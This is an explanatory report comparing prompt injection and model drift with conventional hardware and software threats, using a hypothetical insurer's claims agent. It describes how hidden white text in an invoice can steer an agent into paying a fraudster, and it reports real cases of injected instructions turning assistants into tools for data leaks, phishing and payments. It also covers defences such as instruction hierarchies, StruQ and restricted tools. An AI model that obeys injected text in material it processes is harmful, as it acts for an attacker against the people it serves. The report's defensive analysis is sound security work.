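# Prompt injection and model drift compared with hardware and software threats

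## What kinds of threat are being compared?

Prompt injection and model drift are two ways in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system can go wrong after its owner has tested it and put it into service. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the system should only process, and the system follows them. In model drift, a model's behaviour or accuracy moves away from what the tests found, usually without an attacker. Computer systems suffered both attacks and ordinary failures long before language models. Intruders exploit flaws in programs, tamper with machines and work out secrets from a chip's power consumption, while memory chips fail and updates break things that used to work. Engineers have spent decades building defences against these threats, and how many of those defences help with AI systems depends on how similar the threats are.

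### An insurer with two models

An insurer might use two models to handle claims sent by email. A language-model assistant reads each message, looks up the sender's policy and requests a payment if one seems due. A fraud model scores every claim, and staff examine the high-scoring ones by hand.

Both models consist mainly of weights, which are numbers set during training that the model uses to turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Unlike ordinary program code, weights are not written by hand, and nobody can reliably tell from reading them what the model will do.

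A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The prompt is everything the model receives before it begins to answer. The claims assistant's prompt consists of the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's email and any policy records the software has fetched.

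A language model by itself produces only text. It becomes an agent when a program connects it to tools, such as email or a database, that let it act. The model writes a request, for example to look up the record for a policy number. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes such agents as running complex workflows with little or no human intervention. It also treats the AI as one component in a larger system of software, storage and hardware, any part of which can fail.

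The fraud model is a classifier, which predicts which of a fixed set of categories an input belongs to. It takes fields such as the amount claimed and the age of the policy, and returns a number between 0 and 1. It has no standing instructions that an email could override, and it can't call tools. It can flag an honest claim or pass a dishonest one. The insurer can count the first kind of mistake fairly well, but the second less well, because nobody investigates most of the claims that pass. The assistant's output is open-ended, and some of it triggers other software. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, make a similar division between predictive and generative AI, but they note that generative models can do predictive jobs too. If the insurer used a language model to score claims from their free text, injected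 instructions could change the score as well.

| Component | What it reads | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Claims assistant: a language model on an outside provider's servers | System prompt, emails, attachments, tool results | Write replies and tool requests |
| Connecting program: ordinary code on the insurer's server | Everything that passes between the assistant and the tools | Assemble the prompt and run tool requests |
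| Email tool | The claims inbox | Send messages to customers |
| Policy lookup | Policy records | Return records, without changing them |
| Payment tool | Payee and amount | Submit a payment request |
| Fraud model: a classifier on the insurer's own server | The fields of each claim | Return a score |

### The five threats

Prompt injection happens when a system gives a language model untrusted text to process and the model treats it as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places this text in a document, email or web page that the model later reads, so the attacker never interacts with the system directly.

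Model drift is any change after release that makes a model's behaviour or accuracy differ from what its owner tested. It includes data drift (a change in the inputs a model receives), concept drift (a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers) and hosted-model change. In hosted-model change, a provider alters the model, its serving software or the surrounding product while customers keep using it under the same name.

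A software exploit is an input or action that uses a flaw in a program's code to make the program do something it was designed not to do. A typical flaw is an unchecked buffer, an area of memory that a program copies input into without checking that it fits.

Physical tampering means altering or interfering with a device through direct access to its hardware. It overlaps with the memory-fault attack, which deliberately changes stored bits, either by physical means or with software that disturbs the chip. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues give a hairdryer aimed at a memory chip as an example of the physical method.

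A side channel leaks information through how a system runs, such as its timing, power use or message sizes, rather than through its intended output. Attackers mostly use side channels to steal secrets such as cryptographic keys, but Vassilev and colleagues also cite researchers who recovered simple neural networks from electromagnetic emissions.

### Attacks and faults

Drift is the only one of the five threats without an adversary. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham explain why an adversary makes engineering much harder. Researchers kept finding bugs in well-known cryptographic protocols years after publication, even though an exchange of perhaps two to five messages seems easy to get right. The protocols were hard to get right because an opponent could alter messages at will. Anderson and Needham wrote that designing for such an opponent amounts to programming a computer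 whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with what he calls Murphy's computer, which only has to survive random errors and mistakes.

A bit in memory can flip by accident or because of an attack. A stray alpha particle can cause such an accident, and *Schneider on Security* classes these events with earthquakes and thunderstorms, as natural causes whose rates people cannot control. Natural causes also have no incentives, whereas an attacker will try to flip a bit that matters and will try again after a failure.

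Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful emails. If the harm is accidental, one in a hundred gets through, and that rate stays the same from month to month. But an attacker can send a hundred different wordings. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked.

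Redundancy has a similar limitation. Avižienis and colleagues point out that identical copies of a machine protect against physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently, but not against a repeatable design fault, which every copy shares. A second copy of the claims assistant would keep the service running if a server broke, but would offer little protection against a malicious email because both copies have the same weakness.

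Avižienis and colleagues use "fault" for the cause of any error, so they count an attack as a malicious external fault. In their scheme, a fault causes an error (a wrong part of the system's state), which can lead to a failure, when the service that users receive departs from correct service. An external fault can do harm only where a vulnerability, which is an internal fault, already exists. In the insurer's case, the malicious email is the external fault, the model's inability to keep instructions separate from material is the vulnerability, the unwarranted payment request is the error, and the failure occurs when the money is paid out. Engineers ordinarily use "fault" more narrowly, for causes that involve no adversary, and in that sense it contrasts with "attack".

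Drift in this sense is normally a fault and a risk to reliability. For example, as repair costs rise and customers buy different cars, a fraud model trained on older insurance claims begins to flag honest people. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such cases from their taxonomy, along with any other inaccuracy that arises outside adversarial use.

Model drift becomes a security risk when an adversary causes it or benefits from it. A fraud ring that learns which claims pass can make its own claims resemble them, and the model's accuracy will fall much as it would after an innocent change in customers' habits. If the insurer retrains the model on recent claims, the ring can also submit claims chosen to influence the next version, which is a form of data poisoning. In other cases the attacker plays no part in the change. Suppose the insurer tested its assistant against a set of injected emails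 in March, and the provider replaced the model in May. The March results no longer apply, and if the new model follows injected instructions that the old one ignored, the update has unintentionally opened a vulnerability. The fraud model is itself a security control, so even innocent drift may let more fraud through.

The insurer cannot tell from the symptoms alone whether it faces an attack or ordinary drift. Smith and Ingram list degraded accuracy and floods of false positives among the things attackers now aim for when they break into AI systems, but drift can also cause both.

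### What a failure can harm

Security engineers usually divide security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Avižienis and colleagues define confidentiality as the absence of unauthorised disclosure, integrity as the absence of improper alterations, and availability as readiness for correct service. A medical letter sent to a stranger breaches confidentiality, an improperly changed payee breaches integrity, and an assistant that stops answering has lost availability. None of these losses requires an attacker. The textbook chapter *Security & Privacy*, from MLSysBook, gives the example of a language model that memorises snippets of patients' conversations from its training data and later repeats them to a user of a public chatbot.

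Integrity has a second meaning in AI security. An injected email changes neither the weights nor the program code, so both would still match trusted copies if the insurer compared them after the attack. Vassilev and colleagues therefore define an integrity violation by its effect: the attacker forces the system to perform against its intended objectives and produce outputs that serve the attacker's. A check on stored files can confirm that they are unaltered, which is the older meaning of integrity, but still miss this kind of violation.

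Drift mostly harms reliability, the continuity of correct service, which Avižienis and colleagues place under dependability and not among the three components of security.

### Six points of comparison

Six questions make threats as different as a hairdryer and an email comparable:

1. Who or what causes the failure?
2. What access does the cause need?
3. Does it harm confidentiality, integrity, availability or reliability?
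4. Can an investigator reproduce it?
5. How can the owner detect it?
6. Can a repair remove it for good?

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on systems that combine several models and programs, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) rank attackers' access in four levels. The lowest is remote software access, which an outsider has through a public interface. Privileged software access means control of the operating system or something equally powerful. Digital hardware access lets an attacker observe hardware measurements, often from a program running on the same cloud machine. Physical access allows memory dumps and the use of debugging ports. Banerjee and colleagues associate the higher levels with more severe impact. The insurer's case fits that ranking badly, because a stranger who can only send an email may be able to trigger a payment. The harm depends on what the assistant is allowed to do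 as well as on the attacker's access.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which an engineer can reproduce at will, from elusive faults, which depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Most faults that remain in large programs are elusive. Language models add randomness because the software commonly samples each token according to the model's probabilities. The same malicious email may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal in a stated test. The fraud model, by contrast, should give an old claim the same score every time if its weights and software are unchanged, even after concept drift has made that score wrong.

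Detection depends first on whether a failure produces a signal. A crashed server usually does, but a payment to a fraudster looks much like any other payment, and a side-channel attack leaves the output correct. Detectors can also miss failures and raise false alarms, and a claims department that receives too many false alarms may stop reading them.

Permanent repair is easiest to picture for a software flaw, which a programmer can remove by adding a missing buffer check. For widely used machine-learning methods, Vassilev and colleagues find nothing like the formal security proofs available in parts of cryptography. Many defences are in use because they appear to work, and a new attack technique may defeat them. Retraining can correct a drifted model, but only until the world changes again. Repair also depends on who controls the system. Avižienis and colleagues mention the hardware of a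 deep space probe as something that nobody can practically repair, and an insurer that rents a hosted model is little more able to repair the model's weights.

### Where each threat would enter

Prompt injection would reach the insurer through its inbox. The attacker needs only the claims address, and could put the injected text in the email itself or in an attached garage invoice. The harm would be done through the email tool or the payment tool.

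Software exploits can start in more places, including the connecting program, the libraries that open attachments and the files that hold a model's weights. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public repository. The models used a file format that can run code when a program loads the file. An insurer that downloaded its fraud model in such a file could lose control of the server when it loaded the model. Smith and Ingram judge that such attacks are often more practical than mathematically crafted inputs, provided the attacker can get the necessary access.

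Physical tampering would take place in the insurer's server room, where the fraud model runs, or in the provider's data centre. Software attacks that cause memory faults require less access. Rowhammer, for example, disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker needs to control only an ordinary, unprivileged process on the same machine as the model.

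Side channels are open to anyone who can observe the system at work. An eavesdropper between the insurer and the provider who cannot read the encrypted traffic may still see the size and timing of the messages. Another customer sharing the provider's hardware may be able to measure how the assistant's work affects the machine.

Drift can happen without an attacker. The fraud model drifts when ordinary claims change after a hailstorm, the introduction of a new kind of policy or a rise in garage repair prices. The claims assistant drifts when the provider updates the model, possibly without telling the insurer.

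## How does prompt injection work, and what harm has it done?

A stranger's email can trigger a payment because the claims assistant receives everything through one input. The connecting program joins the system prompt, the email, any attachment and any policy records into a single sequence of tokens. The model then computes its next token from the whole sequence, regardless of who wrote each part.

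### One sequence of tokens

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers on attacks and defences, describes an agent's work as a loop. The result of each tool request is added to the context, which is everything the model can currently read, and the model then continues. Ordinary programs keep separate interfaces for different kinds of input, but an agent's context holds the developer's instructions alongside text that nobody has vetted, and each pass through the loop can add more of that text.

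Developers' software puts special tokens, called role markers, around the system prompt, the user's message and each tool result. Model makers can also train a model to give text under the system marker more weight than text under the others. But a role marker affects the output in the same way as every other token, by making some continuations more probable and others less.

Markers influence a model but do not bind it, as some invented figures show. Suppose the assistant has a 1 per cent chance of starting a payment request after reading an ordinary invoice. An instruction to pay might raise this to 90 per cent if placed in the system prompt, but only to 5 per cent if placed in an attachment with the right marker. The marker makes the attack much less likely to succeed, but no rule keeps the figure at 1 per cent, and another wording might raise it to 50. In an operating system, by contrast,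 if a program lacks permission to write to a file, the write fails however the request is worded.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to competition for attention, the part of the model's calculation that sets how strongly each earlier token affects the next one. Injected text can draw influence away from the system prompt, especially if it sounds authoritative or comes late in the sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says developers make the mistake of combining their own instructions with untrusted content and then treating the answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two. He writes that the model has no such boundary, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'".

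### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system's own interface. If the insurer offered its assistant as a chat window, a claimant could try to persuade it to break the insurer's rules. In indirect injection, the instruction sits in material such as an email, and the person using the assistant may be the victim. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that such an attack may not need any input from the user. Wang and colleagues add a third route, through poisoned training data or reference databases. Of the 37 attack papers they reviewed, 20 studied indirect injection and 17 studied direct injection.

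Jailbreaking means persuading a model to produce something that its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection can instead request part of the assistant's normal job, such as paying a windscreen claim, and be harmful only because the wrong person gave the instruction. A model that refuses every dangerous request could therefore still pay the wrong person. Wang and colleagues leave jailbreaking papers out of their agent-focused review, but some writers call any direct attack on a chatbot a jailbreak. The techniques also overlap, because attackers can use jailbreaking phrases in injected text to weaken the model's existing constraints.

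### A claim with a sentence for the assistant

Suppose a fraudster takes out a cheap insurance policy and emails a claim for a broken windscreen, with a garage invoice attached. The invoice contains a sentence in white type on a white background, addressed to any AI that handles the claim. The sentence presents the claim as already approved and gives an account to pay.

A clerk who opened the invoice would see nothing odd, but the insurer's software extracts the text and discards the colours, so the injected sentence reaches the model looking like the rest of the invoice. The assistant first writes a request to look up the policy, as it does for every claim. The connecting program runs the lookup and adds the record to the context. If the injected sentence influences the model's next output enough, the assistant then writes a payment request containing the fraudster's account number. Because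 the request is correctly formatted, the connecting program passes it to the payment tool.

None of the usual checks gets in the way:

| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | Does the message carry malware or a forged sender? | No, it carries only text from a real address |
| Model provider's login | Does the prompt come from a paying customer? | Yes, the insurer's key is valid |
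| Policy lookup | May the assistant read this record? | Yes |
| Encryption between the servers | Did anyone alter the request on the way? | No |
| Payment tool | May the assistant request a payment of this size? | Yes |

Each check works as designed. The assistant has permission to request payments, and no check determines whose wishes the request reflects. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The fraud model might not help either, because the sentence isn't part of its input. A clerk could catch the fraud by comparing the account number with the garage's details, which would be a check on the claim rather than on access.

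### Demonstrated vulnerabilities

Researchers described the problem before agents were common. Preamble, an AI security company, reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, would drop its assigned task and follow instructions in the text it was supposed to process. Simon Willison, a software developer, named the attack on 12 September by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

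Greshake and colleagues extended the idea to indirect injection in 2023 and demonstrated it against several applications already in use, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes a later benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, with 1,054 test cases. In it, attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded about one time in four, and more often when the testers reinforced the injected instruction. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so that rate is weak evidence about current models.

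The best-known demonstration against a commercial product is EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can draw on a user's emails and documents. An attacker could exploit it by sending an email, without an account on the victim's system. Benjamin Smith (2026), a lawyer, writes in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* that one email could make the assistant leak sensitive data even if the user never opened it or clicked on anything. Aim Security, a company that sold protection for AI systems, found the flaw. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and said that the flaw had not affected any customer.

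A demonstration at the Dutch bank Bunq comes closer to the insurer's case. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe sending a customer €0.02 with an injected instruction in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant also fetched the description, and the injected text could turn its answer into a phishing message. The customer would have read it in the bank's own app, where people have little reason to be suspicious. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells security for AI agents, and found the weakness while testing the system with the bank. They do not report that any customer lost money.

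Researchers still find such weaknesses in newer agents. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The cases included an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and another that used an agent's stored memory.

### Attempts found in the wild

Researchers have searched the public web for prompt injections to learn what people actually try, beyond what demonstrations have shown to be possible. Anyone can plant text there for an AI agent to read.

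*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) describes the largest search for injections with published counts. Its team came from a German research centre and the University of Louisiana, with one independent researcher, rather than from a security vendor. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches by hand or in groups to remove tutorials and news articles, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two search engines for internet-connected machines raised the total to 15,387.

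Some 8,900 of these injections tried to disrupt the system reading them, for example by making it produce random output. About 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 promoted products, sources or job candidates. Only 13 sought confidential data. Some injections had more than one purpose. In the Common Crawl sample, the website's own operator had planted four in five injections, so the typical injection on the web seems to be a site owner's objection to AI scrapers.

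Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise 100 pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Small models followed the injected instruction in 8 per cent of runs when they received the page as plain text. Models whose developers keep the weights private did so in 0.6 per cent of runs across all formats. Across all models, plain text had the highest rate of any format, at 3.9 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for the page's full HTML code, probably because the code shows that the text is hidden. This means a higher risk for an insurer whose software reduces every invoice to plain text. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

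These rates are hard to apply to the claims assistant. The models had no tools to misuse, and many of the injections were crude, whereas a fraudster could tailor one to this insurer. A search for known English phrases also misses unfamiliar wordings, so the counts are a lower bound for the pages searched. Common Crawl contains no private email, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common injections are in inboxes.

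Google ran a similar search in 2026, also on Common Crawl. It makes the Gemini models, so it has a commercial interest in how the public sees the problem. Google found mainly pranks, attempts to influence search results, guidance for AI summaries and text to keep AI agents away, along with a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so it's unclear whether that means dozens of pages or thousands.

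Security vendors have published smaller collections that focus on the worst examples. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten from live sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that one of them contained full instructions for an agent to make a $5,000 payment, but it reports no victims. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reported its first observed case of an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Both companies sell security products. Their examples are evidence that some people have criminal aims, but ten selected cases can't be used to estimate how common such people are.

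Zscaler, another security vendor, came closer to finding a victim. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a website that posed as software documentation and told visiting agents to buy a $3 licence key. Zscaler tested the site on an agent running 26 models in turn, and four made the payment. The attacker's wallet had received some money, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, but never the amount the site requested, so the payments may have had nothing to do with the injection.

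People have also put injections into documents they expected an opponent or an official to process, which is closer to the insurer's situation than an injection in a public web page. Smith describes a Brazilian court petition containing an instruction to the court's AI system, which flagged and blocked it. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings, asking any AI reviewer to side with him. The court said it did not use AI to review filings, but it withdrew his right to file electronically.

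### Confirmed losses

Few losses from prompt injection are well documented. The clearest is the theft of about $200,000 in cryptocurrency in May 2026, though it is an imperfect example of prompt injection. It involved Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an automated trader that takes orders in plain language on the same network. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*, the attacker had Grok decode a Morse code message and pass the result to Bankrbot. The decoded text was an order to transfer 3 billion tokens of a currency called DRB. Bankrbot carried it out using a wallet linked to Grok's account.

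A developer at Bankr, the company behind the bot, said 80 per cent of the funds had come back, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. Bankr had once blocked orders in Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but its developers had not carried the block over to the latest version of the agent. They added one after the theft.

Attack of the Fanboy places the case between direct and indirect injection, since the attacker spoke to Grok directly but reached Bankrbot only through Grok's reply. It is also unclear whether either system mistook material for instructions, since Grok translated a message as a user had asked, and Bankrbot was designed to accept orders from Grok's account. The assumption that anything Grok posted reflected the wishes of the wallet's owner was clearly wrong. The claims assistant's payment tool relies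 on much the same assumption about the assistant.

The evidence for a second case at Bankr is weaker. On 19 May the company announced that an attacker had got into 14 wallets, and it promised to refund the losses, which The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts at $170,000 or more. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, attributed the theft to an attack that exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, citing a reply from Bankrbot's account. But one victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) says this suggested that the attacker had obtained the private keys by other means. If so, prompt injection did not cause the loss.

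The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, has made a broader count. The 2026 edition of its list of risks to language-model applications draws on both expert judgement and incident records (OWASP, 2026). The project collected 7,714 records from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to ReversingLabs, a security vendor that spoke to the project's co-chair. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone.

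OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop injection. That may be right, but the count could also be low because attackers have made little use of the technique so far, or because victims fail to recognise it. In the windscreen case, the insurer's log would show an authorised assistant requesting an ordinary payment. Unless somebody examined the invoice text, the insurer would probably record the loss as a false claim.

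## Can prompt injection be repaired like a conventional software flaw?

A conventional repair can make a whole class of inputs harmless, including inputs that nobody has tried yet. If the windscreen fraud had exploited an ordinary programming error, the insurer's programmers could have corrected the code and permanently prevented that kind of attack. SQL injection and the buffer overflow, two older flaws with well-known repairs, resemble prompt injection in that a machine ends up treating outside material as instructions.

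### SQL injection and parameterised queries

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. The insurer's policy lookup might build each command by joining fixed text to whatever surname it receives. For a customer called Patel, the result is harmless:

```
SELECT * FROM policies WHERE surname = 'Patel'
```

For a customer called O'Brien, the same program produces this:

```
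SELECT * FROM policies WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The apostrophe in the name ends the quoted text early, so the database reads the rest of the name as part of the command and reports an error. This error is accidental. An attacker would choose the text after the apostrophe so that it formed valid SQL, and the database would run it with the lookup program's permissions.

A parameterised query keeps the two apart:

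```
SELECT * FROM policies WHERE surname = ?
```

The program sends the surname separately. The database works out the command's structure with the question mark in place of the surname, and only then compares the surname with those on file, so an apostrophe cannot change the command. The lookup finds O'Brien's policies, and an attacker's text matches no customer. However, a placeholder can only stand for a value, so a program that lets outsiders choose something else, such as which table to search, needs a separate check.

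### Buffer overflows and protected memory

When a program calls a function, it stores the address where it should resume after the function ends, often near the function's buffers. If the program doesn't check the length of an input, an overlong one can overflow a buffer and overwrite that address. In the classic attack, the input contained machine code and the new address pointed to it, so the processor ran the attacker's code.

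Non-executable memory blocks that last step. The operating system marks the areas that hold input as data, and the processor will not run instructions from them. The program usually crashes, which makes it unavailable but keeps the attacker from taking control. The overflow still happens, however, and attackers learned to redirect a program to fragments of its own legitimate code, which the processor must be able to run.

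Memory tagging is designed to catch the overflow itself. In Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, each small block of memory carries a four-bit tag, and a program can reach the block only through a pointer (a stored address) with the same tag. The tags tie pointers to blocks and don't record which blocks hold code, although David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives this as an example of hardware that separates data from instructions. Four bits allow only 16 values, so a stray pointer with a random tag will match about one time in 16. A length check in the source code removes the flaw without depending on chance, as does a programming language that checks every access automatically.

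### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025, David C argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar repair. He had noticed that security professionals with experience of web applications often assumed the two were alike. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model processes everything as a single sequence of tokens, so it has no such boundary to enforce. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fix SQL injection.

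In his view, training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data for it, imposes a distinction between the two on a technology that lacks one. These methods can still make attacks harder. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The claims assistant has another problem that even perfect labels would not solve. A policy lookup only compares the customer's surname with other surnames, but a customer's email is supposed to influence what the assistant does. If a customer asks the insurer to pay the garage directly, the assistant should consider the request. The fraudster also requests a payment, through the invoice. The two requests differ in what each sender is entitled to ask for, and the assistant can't establish that from the wording.

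### Hardy's confused deputy

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts a term from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an article about a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write to its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

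Neither the compiler nor the operating system had malfunctioned. The compiler held permissions from both the company and the user, and could not specify which it was using for a particular write. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to pass, and the compiler would not need to use its own.

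The comparison draws attention to the authority behind the action rather than the injected text. In the windscreen case, that authority is the insurer's. David C concludes that the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. An insurer can work this out without predicting what malicious emails will say.

However, Hardy's repair does not fully work for language models. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could attach the right capability to each. A payment request from the claims assistant depends on the system prompt, the email and the invoice together, and nothing in the model's calculation records on whose behalf it produced the request. David C therefore argues that developers can correct a classical confused deputy but can only limit the likelihood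 and impact of a confused language model. He adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

### Is SQL injection now rare?

David C says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and that a decade of breaches led to better defaults that made the flaw rare in websites. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations breached. David C fears that prompt injection could cause a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for it.

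Figures on newly published vulnerabilities don't suggest that SQL injection is rare. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of flaw that cause vulnerabilities. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks weaknesses by combining the number of published vulnerabilities each caused with their average severity. SQL injection is second, up from third the year before. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), which covers 39,080 vulnerability records, the number attributed to SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in a year. Some of that increase may reflect better labelling, since the organisations that issue the records supplied a cause for 67 per cent of them, up from 53 per cent.

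Data on actual attacks fit David C's account better. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* ranks the causes of 182 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and SQL injection isn't in the top ten. A closely related flaw, in which outside text becomes part of a command to the operating system, ranks first. MITRE warns that some types of attack are harder to detect than others, which could distort the list. Both rankings also mainly cover software that many organisations install, and a flaw in one company's own website seldom gets a public record. David C could therefore be right about websites, but SQL injection is still common in published software.

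The repair is well established, but the flaw persists because developers don't always use it. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that a review by the US cybersecurity agency CISA blames organisational culture for the survival of such well-understood mistakes. In CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, 41.5 per cent of entries belong to types that have appeared on MITRE's Top 25 list nearly every year since 2019. Memory flaws persist partly because rewriting a large program in a safer language can take years. Writing outside a buffer's bounds ranks fifth on MITRE's list, and three narrower kinds of buffer overflow rank 11th, 14th and 16th.

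An insurer that finds SQL injection in its policy lookup can fix it the same day, even if half the industry has failed to, but it has no equivalent fix for prompt injection in the claims assistant's model.

### Two objections

Some researchers classify prompt injection as one of the established injection flaws. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) map it to the CWE entries for SQL injection, command injection, code injection and cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's script in a visitor's browser. They also map it to confused-deputy attacks and to CWE-1427, an entry specific to language-model prompts. They argue that these attacks share an underlying mechanism and that a language model can pass older attacks along. For example, an email containing a prompt injection might make the claims assistant write a reply with a harmful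 script that then runs in a clerk's browser.

This is useful wherever the model's output enters conventional software. The insurer can strip scripts from the assistant's replies and use parameterised queries for its lookups, and those repairs work however an attacker has manipulated the model. But flaws with the same cause may not have the same fix. Singh and colleagues themselves count adversarial instructions in natural language among the unresolved problems, so their view of the model itself is close to David C.'s.

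In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) believe that careful design may keep a system secure even if its model's vulnerability is not repaired. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Ordinary code has to enforce this, because a second language model acting as a guard could also be deceived.

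Suppose the insurer's payment tool only paid garages on an approved list, using account details that staff had entered earlier. However strongly the sentence in the windscreen invoice influenced the model, it could not get money to the fraudster's account. It might still lead the assistant to pay an approved garage for a repair that never took place. The restriction would also make customers who used an unlisted garage wait for a clerk.

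Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this trade-off. They think agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while handling arbitrary tasks, so they limit what each agent can do. David C likewise recommends safeguards in ordinary code and cites their paper. The two sides differ mainly over what counts as a repair. A narrow claims system could meet a strict security rule, but the model inside it would be as easy to mislead as before.

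### Training a boundary into the model

Model developers have tried to teach models the distinction that a database has built in. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the sources of instructions, with the developer's system prompt at the top, the user below it and tool results at the bottom. They generated examples in which text from a lower level conflicted with a higher one, and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level text. They also trained it to comply with lower-level requests that were compatible, such as a user asking for a reply in Spanish.

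Wallace and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, and reported that robustness improved by up to 63 per cent. The gains extended to some kinds of attack that were missing from the training examples. However, the model also refused some harmless requests. They expected powerful attacks to keep working.

StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues published in 2024, follows the example of parameterised queries more closely. An ordinary program puts the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate sections, divided by reserved marker tokens, and deletes anything in the data that imitates a marker. The researchers then trained the model on examples in which it should ignore stray instructions in the data section. In tests on versions of Llama and Mistral, two small open models, simple handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. StruQ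 was much less effective against attacks that a program had optimised against the model, and on Llama it only reduced the success rate of one such method from 97 to 58 per cent.

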